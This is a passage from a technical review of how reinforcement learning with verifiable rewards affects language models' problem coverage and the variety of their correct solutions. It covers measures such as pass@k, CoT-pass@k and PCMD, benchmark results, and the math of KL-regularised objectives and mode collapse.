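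Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is a poor test for a new idea. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 990 tokens in a 1,000-token response, and 0.01 to each of the ten tokens that carry the key step. The response's perplexity is 1.16, only slightly above the 1.11 it would have if every token had a probability of 0.9. But the base model would write those ten tokens in sequence only once in 10²⁰ attempts. The test does show that RL left the general style of the responses close to the base model's, but not that the base model would find the key steps in any practical number of attempts.

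More direct evidence comes from a disagreement over four AIME24 problems. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reported that a model trained with RL on mathematics and code solved all four within 64 attempts, while its starting model solved none. Yue and colleagues reply on their project page that the starting model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120, and they show a correct line of reasoning for each. The starting model could therefore already produce correct solutions, but the RL-trained model solved more of these problems within 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues also say there that they do not claim RL can never take a model beyond its base, and that larger models and more data might change the result.

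Their last comparison is with distillation, here meaning supervised training on reasoning written by a stronger model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns, whereas RLVR does not.

A model can therefore become more accurate on one attempt without losing coverage. But the comparison does not isolate the training method, because the distilled model learned from a larger teacher that had itself gone through RL, while the RL-trained model had only its own rollouts and a checker. The distilled model's wider coverage is also surprising given the Olmo 3 results, where supervised training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and another teacher removed 62% of the variety in meaning. Evidently,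 a model's answers can become less varied while its coverage grows, if the teacher supplies methods that work on problems the student could not solve.

### Do base models get there by luck?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a 12% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A base model that gives many different answers could also score well at large *k* by chance, while a model that repeats one wrong answer would not.

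*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which describes a successor to that model, attributes the shrinking of its RL gain on AIME25, from 8.3 points at *k* = 8 to 1.2 at *k* = 128, to the narrow range of answers. On LiveCodeBench v6, where a response has to pass tests, the gain at *k* = 128 was still 5 points. The narrow range may not be the whole reason, since two pass@k curves also converge when both models run out of problems they can solve.

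*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure less affected by lucky answers: Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of a model's responses are correct. With τ = 0.2, at least one in five responses must be correct, a rate that blind guessing will not reach on AIME. But the measure also misses real solutions that the model finds less often than that, so it cannot show whether RL removed them.

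Detecting lucky answers without discarding rare solutions requires checking the reasoning. Yue and colleagues did this by hand for the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%.

| Benchmark | Base or starting model: problems with at least one valid solution | RL-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME24, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
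| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Luck explains the correct answers to one of the base model's 25 hard GSM8K problems and two of the RL-trained model's, but the objection is mainly about AIME. The AIME check covers very few problems, and Yue and colleagues had first removed 12 of the 30 because the base model could occasionally answer them without any reasoning. Their curves still followed a similar pattern on the remaining 18, which is useful evidence against the objection. The check cannot show how much luck contributes to the curve for all 30.

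Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the check in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a response as correct only if both the final answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. A model that reaches the right answer three times in 1,024 attempts, each time through bad reasoning, has a pass@1024 of 1 and a CoT-pass@1024 of 0.

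One of their examples is an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B assumed the rhombus was a square, put the intersection of its diagonals at the wrong point, and still got the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers trained from it using RL on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model overtook the RL-trained model as *k* grew, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. Under CoT-pass@k, the RL-trained model was clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the solutions.

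The result did not carry over to the other benchmarks. RL had a less pronounced effect on MATH500 and AMC23, because the base model could reach correct solutions with enough attempts. On Minerva, the RL-trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which had only mathematics problems with integer answers, while Minerva has many physics questions and free-form answers. A similar mismatch may have contributed to the 9-point gap on Minerva, since the SimpleRLZoo models had trained only on GSM8K and MATH problems.

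### Can a model judge the reasoning?

These results depend on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model that checked the reasoning in each response three times. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which accept the reasoning if it passes at least one, most or all of the checks.

The strict rule reduces wrongful approvals only to the extent that the judge's mistakes differ across the three checks, and one model reading the same text three times may well repeat its mistake. Under the lenient rule, wrongful approvals become more likely at large *k*. If the judge approved bad reasoning in 5% of independent checks, a model with 20 lucky answers to a problem, each checked three times, would have a 95% chance of getting at least one approved. That error would mostly help the base model, which has more lucky answers, so it cannot explain the RL-trained model's lead.

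Wrongful rejections are more of a concern. The judge's instructions count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors. Base models often write short solutions, so the judge could reject a sound but terse argument, while the longer responses typical of RL-trained models would be more likely to pass. Wen and colleagues checked for this by reading cases where a model had a small positive pass@k but a CoT-pass@k of zero, and they agreed with the judge that the errors were serious. They do not report a disagreement rate. Before relying on the size of the gap, I would want that rate from readers who did not know which model wrote each solution.

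One of their own experiments suggests that the judge's verdict does not fully measure quality. They fine-tuned the base model on responses from successive stages of RL training. Responses from later stages produced better models, even when the judge had rejected every response in the training set.

### Why answer-only rewards can improve reasoning

RLVR rewards only the answer, so any improvement in reasoning needs an explanation. Wen and colleagues offer a simple one. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β, and a share *p* of the responses reason correctly. In a large group, with σ the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages are

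$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{flawed}] = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

With *p* = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the group's average reward is 0.26. Before the division by σ, the average reward for correct reasoning is 0.64 above that, and for flawed reasoning it is 0.16 below. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, even though a correct answer gets the same reward when the reasoning behind it is flawed.

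This argument applies to the average response to a training problem, not to rare solutions or problems outside the training set, so coverage could still fall even if the argument is right. It also stops applying once every rollout has the right answer, because all advantages are then zero. Wen and colleagues saw this when they repeated DAPO's training. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully learned training problems correctly nearly every time, but for the median problem the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the responses with correct answers.

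Luck probably inflates base models' scores on AIME when *k* is in the hundreds, so crossings there are weak evidence that RL removed anything. Luck is a much less likely explanation for crossings on MATH500, where many answers are fractions, roots or formulas, or on code. Wen and colleagues therefore went too far when they called pass@k itself "a flawed measure of reasoning" in an earlier version of their paper.

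### Code, where guessing rarely works

Yue and colleagues reply to the luck objection by pointing to their coding tests, where the base models also overtook the RL-trained ones. A program is very unlikely to pass a good set of unit tests by chance.

Other coding models give the opposite result. *AceReason-Nemotron* reports that RL raised pass@k on LiveCodeBench v5 and v6 for both a 7B and a 14B model, and that they still led their starting models by about 10 points at *k* = 64. Wen and colleagues re-tested the 7B model on six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts, and found clear improvements over its starting model on most of them. They found the same for Skywork-OR1-7B, which another group trained with RL from the same starting model. At large *k*, Skywork-OR1-7B's entire lead came from medium and hard problems.

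These results address the luck objection, but they don't settle the original question, because tests that are hard to pass by guessing have produced both outcomes. The type of starting model does not explain the difference. AceReason, Skywork-OR1 and DeepCoder all started from a distilled model, yet DeepCoder is one of the two coding models with which Yue and colleagues found a crossing. The recipes also differ in their training problems, length and algorithm settings, and no experiment here varies these one at a time.

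The same starting model gave a different result in mathematics. Wen and colleagues found no distinct gap at large *k* between Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and its starting model on AIME, even with CoT-pass@k. They suspect that the starting model had already learned from distillation most of what it could learn from a reward for correct answers. So their evidence for wider coverage in mathematics comes from one RL-trained model on two competitions of 30 problems each.

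### Four kinds of error

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, approaches the question from the other side and measures which errors RL removes. The method uses pass@1 at temperatures 1.0 and 0.6, together with two scores from 16 samples at 0.6: pass@16, and maj@16, the accuracy of a majority vote. The error rate at temperature 1.0 then splits exactly into four parts:

$$1 - \text{pass@}1_{1.0} = (\text{pass@}1_{0.6} - \text{pass@}1_{1.0}) + (\text{maj@}16 - \text{pass@}1_{0.6}) + (\text{pass@}16 - \text{maj@}16) + (1 - \text{pass@}16)$$

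Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 150 steps of GRPO and measured each part on MATH500:

| Kind of error | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lower temperature would remove it | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| A majority vote would remove it | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| The right answer appears, but is not the most common | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| The right answer never appears in 16 samples | 16.4% | 16.4% |
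| **Total error on one attempt** | **61.2%** | **48.6%** |

The whole net gain came from reducing errors that a user could have removed without training, by lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote. The errors removable by lowering the temperature fell by 8.4 points, two-thirds of the total improvement. Majority-vote accuracy fell slightly, from 68.0% to 66.8%. In this run, GRPO mostly made the model give its most common answer more often.

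Two other models in the same work improved for even simpler reasons. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 9.4% to 63.4% on MATH500 in 25 training steps when it always chose the most likely token, largely because it stopped getting stuck in repetition. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained up to 5.5 points by learning to answer before it reached the length limit. When Fan forced the model to answer at the limit both before and after training, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points.

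Fan concludes that GRPO makes correct answers rarer where they are in the minority. The table supports this only weakly. The third kind of error grew by 1.2 points, a net change of six problems out of 500, and it could have grown because a common wrong answer became more common, without any correct answer becoming rarer. The harder competition problems from AMC 2022–24 are better evidence, because pass@16 fell there from 56.7% to 53.7%, which means correct answers disappeared from some sets of 16. On GSM8K, pass@4 fell from 89.4% to 86.8%.

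Majority voting accuracy did improve in some other experiments, including *DeepSeekMath* and *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. In those experiments, RL must have made the right answer the most common one on some problems where it had not been before, beyond increasing the frequency of the answer that was already most common. Fan's run showed no net gain of this kind.

The unchanged 16.4% is consistent with Yue and colleagues' results. Their GRPO run also showed almost no loss of coverage after 150 steps, and the larger loss came later. Fan names short training as a limitation for this reason. Sixteen samples are also too few to detect most rare solutions. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of missing it in 16 attempts, but only an 8% chance in 256. If RL cut that success rate from 1% to 0.01%, Fan's measure would usually count the problem as never solved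 both before and after, while pass@256 would usually show the loss.

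## Does RL remove alternative solutions to problems the model still solves?

In the small open models that researchers have compared before and after RL, training usually removes alternative solutions to problems the model still solves. Coverage results cannot show this loss. A model that gives the same correct answer every time and a model that alternates between ten correct answers both have a pass@k of 1 at every *k*. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) explain in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that the formula depends only on the probability that a response is correct, not on how the model divides that probability among different correct responses.

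### Measuring variety among correct answers

Suppose a problem has several correct solution modes, and let *q_c* be the share of a model's correct responses that use mode *c*. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, define pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) as

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

PCMD is the chance that two randomly chosen correct responses use different modes, since the square of each mode's share is the chance that both use that mode. If a model splits its correct responses 50/50 between two modes, PCMD is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. With a 95/5 split, it is 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 0.095. It is zero if every correct response uses the same mode.

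The calculation excludes wrong responses. Many other measures mix accuracy with variety, which can reverse the result. In a hypothetical example, a model is right 20% of the time before RL and splits its correct responses 50/50 between two modes. After RL, it is always right, but the split is 95/5.

| Measure | Before RL | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@8 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Expected number of different correct modes in 8 responses | 1.14 | 1.34 |
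| Chance that two responses are both correct and different | 0.02 | 0.095 |
| PCMD | 0.50 | 0.095 |

Only PCMD falls, even though the model now uses its second mode for one in twenty correct responses instead of one in two. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports a real case of this kind. Post-training raised a measure of variety that counts only valid outputs, because more outputs were valid. But among high-quality outputs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

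Entropy over tokens or whole responses also counts mistakes as variety. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose an entropy measure that excludes wrong responses, but it still depends on accuracy as well as variety. They therefore compare the strategies of differently trained models using the same number of correct responses per problem.

Like entropy, PCMD is poor at detecting rare solutions. A model that uses one mode 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a PCMD of 0.18. If ten different modes share that last 10% equally, PCMD is 0.19. The model could therefore lose nine of those ten modes with little change in its score, provided the remaining one took over their share.

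### ModeBench before and after RL

To measure PCMD without a judge model, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark of problems with several correct answers. A program checks each answer and identifies its mode.

| Domain | Task | What defines a mode | Average number of known modes, easiest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph colouring | Colour the remaining points so that no line joins two of the same colour | The colours chosen | 6.3 |
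| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The calculation, ignoring the order of terms in a sum or product | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The four divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | Solve a linear equation by choosing operations from a menu | The sequence of equations along the way | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18 |

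The modes are different routes to one result in Countdown and MathIR, and different answers in the other three domains. Two Python functions with different code count as one mode if they return the same divisors. The prompts ask for only the answer, so the modes do not describe any reasoning behind it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) also uses Countdown, because a program can list every valid solution.

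d'Aliberti and colleagues trained models separately on each domain, with 384 problems, 16 rollouts per problem and eight passes through the data. They used three algorithms: GRPO; Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation; and MaxRL, which gives successes more weight when they are rare. They tested each model on 128 other problems, with 32 responses to each.

Averaged over five training runs, PCMD for Qwen2.5-3B fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and domain. The largest loss was in Python. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, but after Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

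The models lost variety even though Dr. GRPO raised the share of correct responses in all three models across all five domains. Under both Dr. GRPO and GRPO, the average number of correct modes beyond the first in eight responses fell by 42–72% in the models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and by 98–99% in the model with 0.5 billion.

PCMD can only be calculated for problems with at least two correct responses, so the averages before and after training may cover different problems as accuracy changes. To check whether this explained the drop, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new responses per problem for graph colouring and PantryPlan, and used only problems with at least two correct responses both before and after training. PCMD still fell in all 30 Dr. GRPO runs.

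Raising the sampling temperature did not bring the modes back either. The smallest model was sampled after Dr. GRPO at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0, and its highest PCMD in any domain where this could be measured was 0.021.

These are good tests of whether RL can remove alternatives, but weaker evidence of how much it removes in ordinary training. Each run repeats a few hundred short puzzles of one type, while a developer's training mix is far larger and more varied. Some runs also went badly wrong. The smallest model ended up writing exactly the same text in all eight responses to each Python problem.

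The Python figures also depend on a debatable counting rule. For the number 18, a function that returns 3 and one that returns 6 count as different modes, although both describe the same factorisation, 3 × 6. On harder Python problems, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared Dr. GRPO with a version that also replays stored solutions. The replay version produced 0.43 more modes per eight responses, but only 0.08 more when they counted each such pair of divisors as one mode. The fall from 73 problems to 22 may be similarly sensitive to the counting rule.

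### Frontier models on the same problems

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models of 2026, without training them. Average PCMD ranged from 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An even split between two modes would give 0.5. On the hardest graph-colouring problems in this test, all 1,024 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but 95% of pairs of responses to the same problem gave the same colouring. If the model had spread its answers evenly over the valid colourings, about 19% of pairs would have matched.

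Larger samples found few additional modes. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 32 problems per domain at each of three difficulty levels, 512 times each.

| Domain | Average number of different correct modes in 512 responses | Known modes per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph colouring | 1.7–2.6 | about 6 at the easiest level |
| Python | 1.3–3.8 | 222–355 |
| MathIR | 1.0–1.9 | at least 5 |
| PantryPlan | 4.9–6.9 | 16–17 |

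The experiment cannot show that RL caused this concentration, because d'Aliberti and colleagues did not compare these models with their pre-RL versions, which companies rarely release. The concentration could equally come from supervised fine-tuning, which removed most of the variety in the Olmo 3 Think models.

Part of the lack of variety comes from the prompt. The MathIR prompts contained some guidance on how to solve the problem, and neutral wording raised the number of modes in eight correct responses by about 0.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the two harder levels. Turning off reasoning raised PCMD from 0.15 to 0.36 for Grok 4.3 but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts also asked for a single answer, so a model that always gives the same colouring may well be able to give another if asked.

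### Database queries

*EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) found a similar loss on a more practical task, this time starting from a true base model. It trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base to turn questions into SQL database queries and classified the correct queries by structure, so joining two tables counted as a different strategy from filtering through a nested query.

On BIRD, a benchmark built from real-world databases, GRPO and three RL methods designed to preserve variety or improve pass@k all roughly doubled pass@1, from 25% to more than 50%. But the trained models still produced only 34–39% of the correct strategies that the base model had used in 128 responses per question. On databases unlike those in training, they kept 30–37%.

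MaxRL, one of the four, shows why pass@k misses this. Its pass@128 was 73.7%, compared with the base model's 73.6%, so that measure showed no loss. A model that Moussa and colleagues trained with their own replay method had a similar pass@128 of 74.8%, but used 9.1 different correct strategies per question, compared with MaxRL's 6.2.

The retention figures probably overstate the loss somewhat, since a second sample from the base model would also miss some of its rarer strategies. Chance in sampling cannot explain the whole loss, because the share of questions on which the trained models produced the base model's most common strategies also fell, by up to 28 percentage points.

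Some of the strategies counted as correct may also have passed by luck. The checker accepts a query if it returns the expected result on one particular database, which a wrong query can sometimes do.

On some questions, the trained models converged on a strategy that the base model had rarely used. RL can therefore reduce variety without simply making the base model's most common strategies more common.

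Losing alternatives matters most when they mean different things. A request for the "employees of a department" could refer to current employees or to everyone who has ever worked there. Moussa and colleagues tested the models on AmbiQT, a set of questions with two valid readings each. Within 128 responses, the base model wrote a correct query for both readings on 37.0% of the questions, compared with 4.2% for the GRPO model. For most of these questions, a user who wanted the other reading would not get it from the GRPO model by asking again.

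### Different wording or a different method?

Mathematical solutions are harder to classify because no simple program can determine whether two proofs use the same idea. Researchers often compare the wording or final answers instead, which can be misleading.

Rath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school problems using either GRPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model generates eight solutions to a problem and learns to imitate the shortest correct one. The table shows how three measures of variety changed during training and gives pass@k at the end of it.

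| Measure | GRPO | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in next-token entropy | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| Change in entropy over final answers | −0.164 | +0.091 |
| Change in number of different final answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Final pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Final pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |

All three measures fell under GRPO and rose under rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but pass@32 was nearly the same. Pass@k can therefore miss large changes in a model's outputs. However, these results do not show that GRPO removed correct methods. Each problem has only one correct final answer, so any additional answers are wrong, and the GRPO model made fewer mistakes. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong responses, the difference in variety shrank to 2–3%.

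Their better evidence uses only correct solutions. They pooled these for each problem and calculated the share of three-word sequences that were distinct. The share was 15% lower for GRPO, and 14% lower after they cut the solutions to a common maximum length. However, the GRPO model had about 11% more correct solutions in the pool, which gives phrases more chances to repeat. The comparison also measures wording, and it is between two trained models, not between a model before and after RL.

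Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether a solution's wording reliably indicates its method. They count two solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint, such as using coordinates instead of classical geometry. Two annotators judged each of 80 pairs of correct solutions and agreed on 80% of the pairs.

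Lee and colleagues tested the usual measures of diversity by rewording solutions without changing the approach. Measures based on shared word pairs and on similarity of meaning rated two solutions with the same approach as more different than two with different approaches. Such measures can therefore rise when a model only varies its phrasing.

They used GPT-5.2 to group solutions by approach instead. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed. They then trained two base models with GRPO for 100 steps and counted the different approaches among 16 correct solutions per problem.

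| Model | Pass@32, before → after GRPO | Approaches in 16 correct solutions, before → after GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% → 64.4% | 2.30 → 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5% → 71.7% | 1.96 → 1.76 |

Problem coverage, measured by pass@32, rose on OlympiadBench, while the number of approaches fell on a different set of 150 MATH problems that each have at least three workable approaches. Every count of approaches uses 16 correct solutions, so a change in accuracy cannot directly explain the fall.

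The result for the 3B model is fairly solid. Three training runs with different random seeds averaged 1.71 approaches, and with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the number fell from 2.13 to 1.79. The 7B result is less certain because it comes from one run and the drop was only 0.2, while the 3B runs differed from each other by about 0.1.

Lee and colleagues also tested DIVER, an RL method that can reward varied text. It made the solutions more varied in wording but did not preserve more approaches than plain GRPO. Between steps 25 and 100, 81% of the gain in variety in wording came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

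Using several approaches can improve accuracy. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to use particular approaches and took a majority vote over 16 solutions. The vote was right 58.1% of the time when all 16 used one approach and 64.9% when they covered four.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the model solve the problem within *k* attempts? | Pass@k | Ignores how many ways the model solves it |
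| How evenly does the model use its correct modes? | PCMD | Barely registers rare modes |
| How many different correct answers will a user get from *k* attempts? | Number of different correct modes in *k* responses | Rises with accuracy |
| Which of the earlier model's solutions can the new model still produce? | Strategy retention | Needs a repeat sample from the earlier model as a baseline |
| Does the model use fewer mathematical methods? | Number of approaches in a fixed number of correct solutions | Depends on a human or model judge |
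| Has next-token sampling become less random? | Next-token entropy | Includes wording and mistakes |

When studying rare solutions, the number of correct responses matters as much as the choice of measure. The before-and-after tests on ModeBench used at most 64 responses per problem, and Lee and colleagues counted approaches in sets of 16. These samples are large enough to show that RL made common alternatives less common, but too small to show what happened to most rare ones.

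## Why does RL favour common solutions over rare ones?

With pass-or-fail rewards, as in RLVR, RL favours common solutions mainly because of the training process. The objective doesn't reward a model for dropping a rare correct solution, but each update tends to raise the probability of common solutions more than that of rare ones, and the difference compounds. With the graded rewards of RLHF, the objective itself can also favour a narrow set of responses, because it turns small differences in score into very large differences in probability.

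### The best policy under a KL penalty

For example, a problem might have two correct solutions. Before RL, the model uses the common one with probability 0.09 and the rare one with probability 0.01, and is wrong the other 90% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the RLVR objective is the probability of a correct response, so a policy that always uses the common solution scores 1, and so does any policy that uses only a mixture of the two. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) both start from the fact that the objective scores these policies equally.

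A KL penalty breaks the tie. The objective *J*(π) is then the expected reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the reference model. To find its maximum, define a new distribution, where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving this for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the objective gives

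$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the single best policy. Under it, the ratio between two responses *a* and *b* is

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If both solutions earn a reward of 1, the exponential equals 1 and they keep their 9-to-1 ratio. Wrong answers become rarer relative to correct ones by a factor of e^(1/β), which nearly eliminates them at β = 0.01. The two solutions end up with probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.10. The rare solution becomes ten times as likely, and its chance of appearing in eight attempts rises from 7.7% to 57%. PCMD stays at 0.18. A model that reached this optimum would lose neither coverage nor variety among its correct answers on the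 problems it trained on, so the losses in real RLVR runs need another explanation.

Graded rewards are different because they can favour one correct answer over another. Suppose a reward model gives two correct and equally likely answers scores of 0.9 and 0.8 because one is friendlier. At β = 0.01, the gap of 0.1 multiplies their ratio by e^10, or about 22,000, so users would almost never see the less friendly answer. But the optimum does not specifically favour common answers. If the rare solution in the first example scored 0.022 more than the common one, the two would end up equally likely, and with a larger lead the rare one would be more likely.

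### Is the objective itself to blame?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimal solution to the objective developers set often has less variety than the original model. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses that were equally likely before RL makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at the optimum. When the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps any imbalance the model had before RL, whatever the value of β.

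The second point explains why RL doesn't add variety among correct answers, but not why RL removes it. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward response has high probability. If a model splits its correct answers 99 to 1 between two solutions both before and after RL, its distribution isn't multimodal by this definition, even though RL hasn't reduced its variety.

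They extend the argument to forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. Researchers have often expected it to protect rare responses, because it heavily penalises a policy that almost never produces something the reference model does produce. Its optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded answers again keep their original ratio. For unequal rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues describe both kinds of penalty as producing concentrated optima, but the degree differs enormously. With two equally likely answers, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the forward version gives a ratio of about 20 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 for the reverse version. The lower-scoring answer would keep almost 5% of the probability, enough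 to appear in most sets of 64 responses.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), rescales the rewards so that the optimum is even. Among the responses that pass a quality threshold, MARA picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, *z*, as an anchor. Every other good response *y* then gets the reward

$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

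In the 9-to-1 example at β = 0.01, the rare solution would get a reward of 1.022 instead of 1, which cancels its disadvantage at the optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Under ordinary KL-penalised RL, all but one run ended up outputting a single number, usually 1, which the model had already favoured. With MARA, many runs output the two numbers almost equally often. The optimum of the ordinary objective would have kept the model's original mix of 1s and 2s, so unless that mix was already extremely lopsided, the collapse came from the training process rather than the objective.

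The evidence for MARA is weaker on open-ended chat prompts. Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 4.01 functionally different responses before RL, 3.96 after GRPO, 4.14 after MARA with reverse KL, and 4.62 after MARA with forward KL. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL result stands out. MARA also has a problem with long responses, because π_ref(*y*) is the probability of an exact wording. Two 500-token solutions that use the same method could easily differ by 100 in log-probability. At β = 0.001, the less likely one would earn an extra reward of 0.1 just for its wording.

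### The feedback loop

The simplest model of training treats the policy as a choice among a fixed list of solutions. Each solution *i* has a score *z_i*, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: *p_i* is e^(*z_i*) divided by the sum of all such terms. A small step in the direction that most increases expected reward changes each score at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i A_i$$

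where *A_i* is the solution's advantage. In the running example, the average reward is 0.1 and both correct solutions have an advantage of 0.9. The common solution's score therefore rises at a rate of 0.081 and the rare one's at 0.009. The rewards are equal, but the common solution gets nine times the push because the policy produces it nine times as often.

The table follows this equation through training. It assumes a single wrong answer, no KL penalty and no randomness in the updates.

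| Accuracy | Common solution | Rare solution | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (before RL) | 0.090 | 0.010 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.481 | 0.019 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.888 | 0.012 | 73 |
| 99% | 0.986 | 0.004 | 238 |

At first, the rare and common solutions both become more likely as probability shifts away from the wrong answer. Later, the rare solution's probability falls, and by the time accuracy reaches 99% it is lower than before training. At the KL-penalised optimum, it would be 0.10, with nearly the same expected reward.

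Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same dynamics and conclude that collapse is inevitable for any method that maximises expected reward. They illustrate the effect with a grid that has two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both goals early in training but ended up going almost only to the one with 35 paths. By analogy, a mathematical method that can be written out in many ways may start with an advantage over an equally good one that can be written out in fewer.

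Their conclusion is too general. They say it holds for any optimisation algorithm, but it relies on ordinary gradient steps applied to softmax scores. A rule that moved each score by its advantage alone, without the factor *p_i*, would keep the 9-to-1 ratio throughout. They also say the ratio grows exponentially, but with equal pass-or-fail rewards, the advantages shrink as accuracy rises, so the growth slows.

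### Small groups of rollouts

Real training estimates these pushes from a few rollouts. A group of eight has a 53% chance of including the common solution at least once, but only a 7.7% chance of including the rare one. In a GRPO update to this simple model, a correct solution's score rises once for every copy in the group, so an absent solution gets no push. A solution with a constant probability of 0.01 would appear only about 1.3 times per problem over one of d'Aliberti and colleagues' full ModeBench runs.

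Lochab and colleagues calculate the expected change in the log-ratio between two correct solutions in one update with *K* rollouts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{p_1}{p_2}\right] = \eta\, A^+ K\, (p_1 - p_2)$$

Here η is the learning rate and *A*⁺ is the advantage that all correct responses share. The common solution's lead grows faster as it widens. Once a solution's probability is far below 1/*K*, most groups don't include it, and Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible. That is somewhat too strong, since a solution with probability 0.004 would still appear in about 3% of groups of eight. But few training runs revisit a problem often enough for these appearances to restore it.

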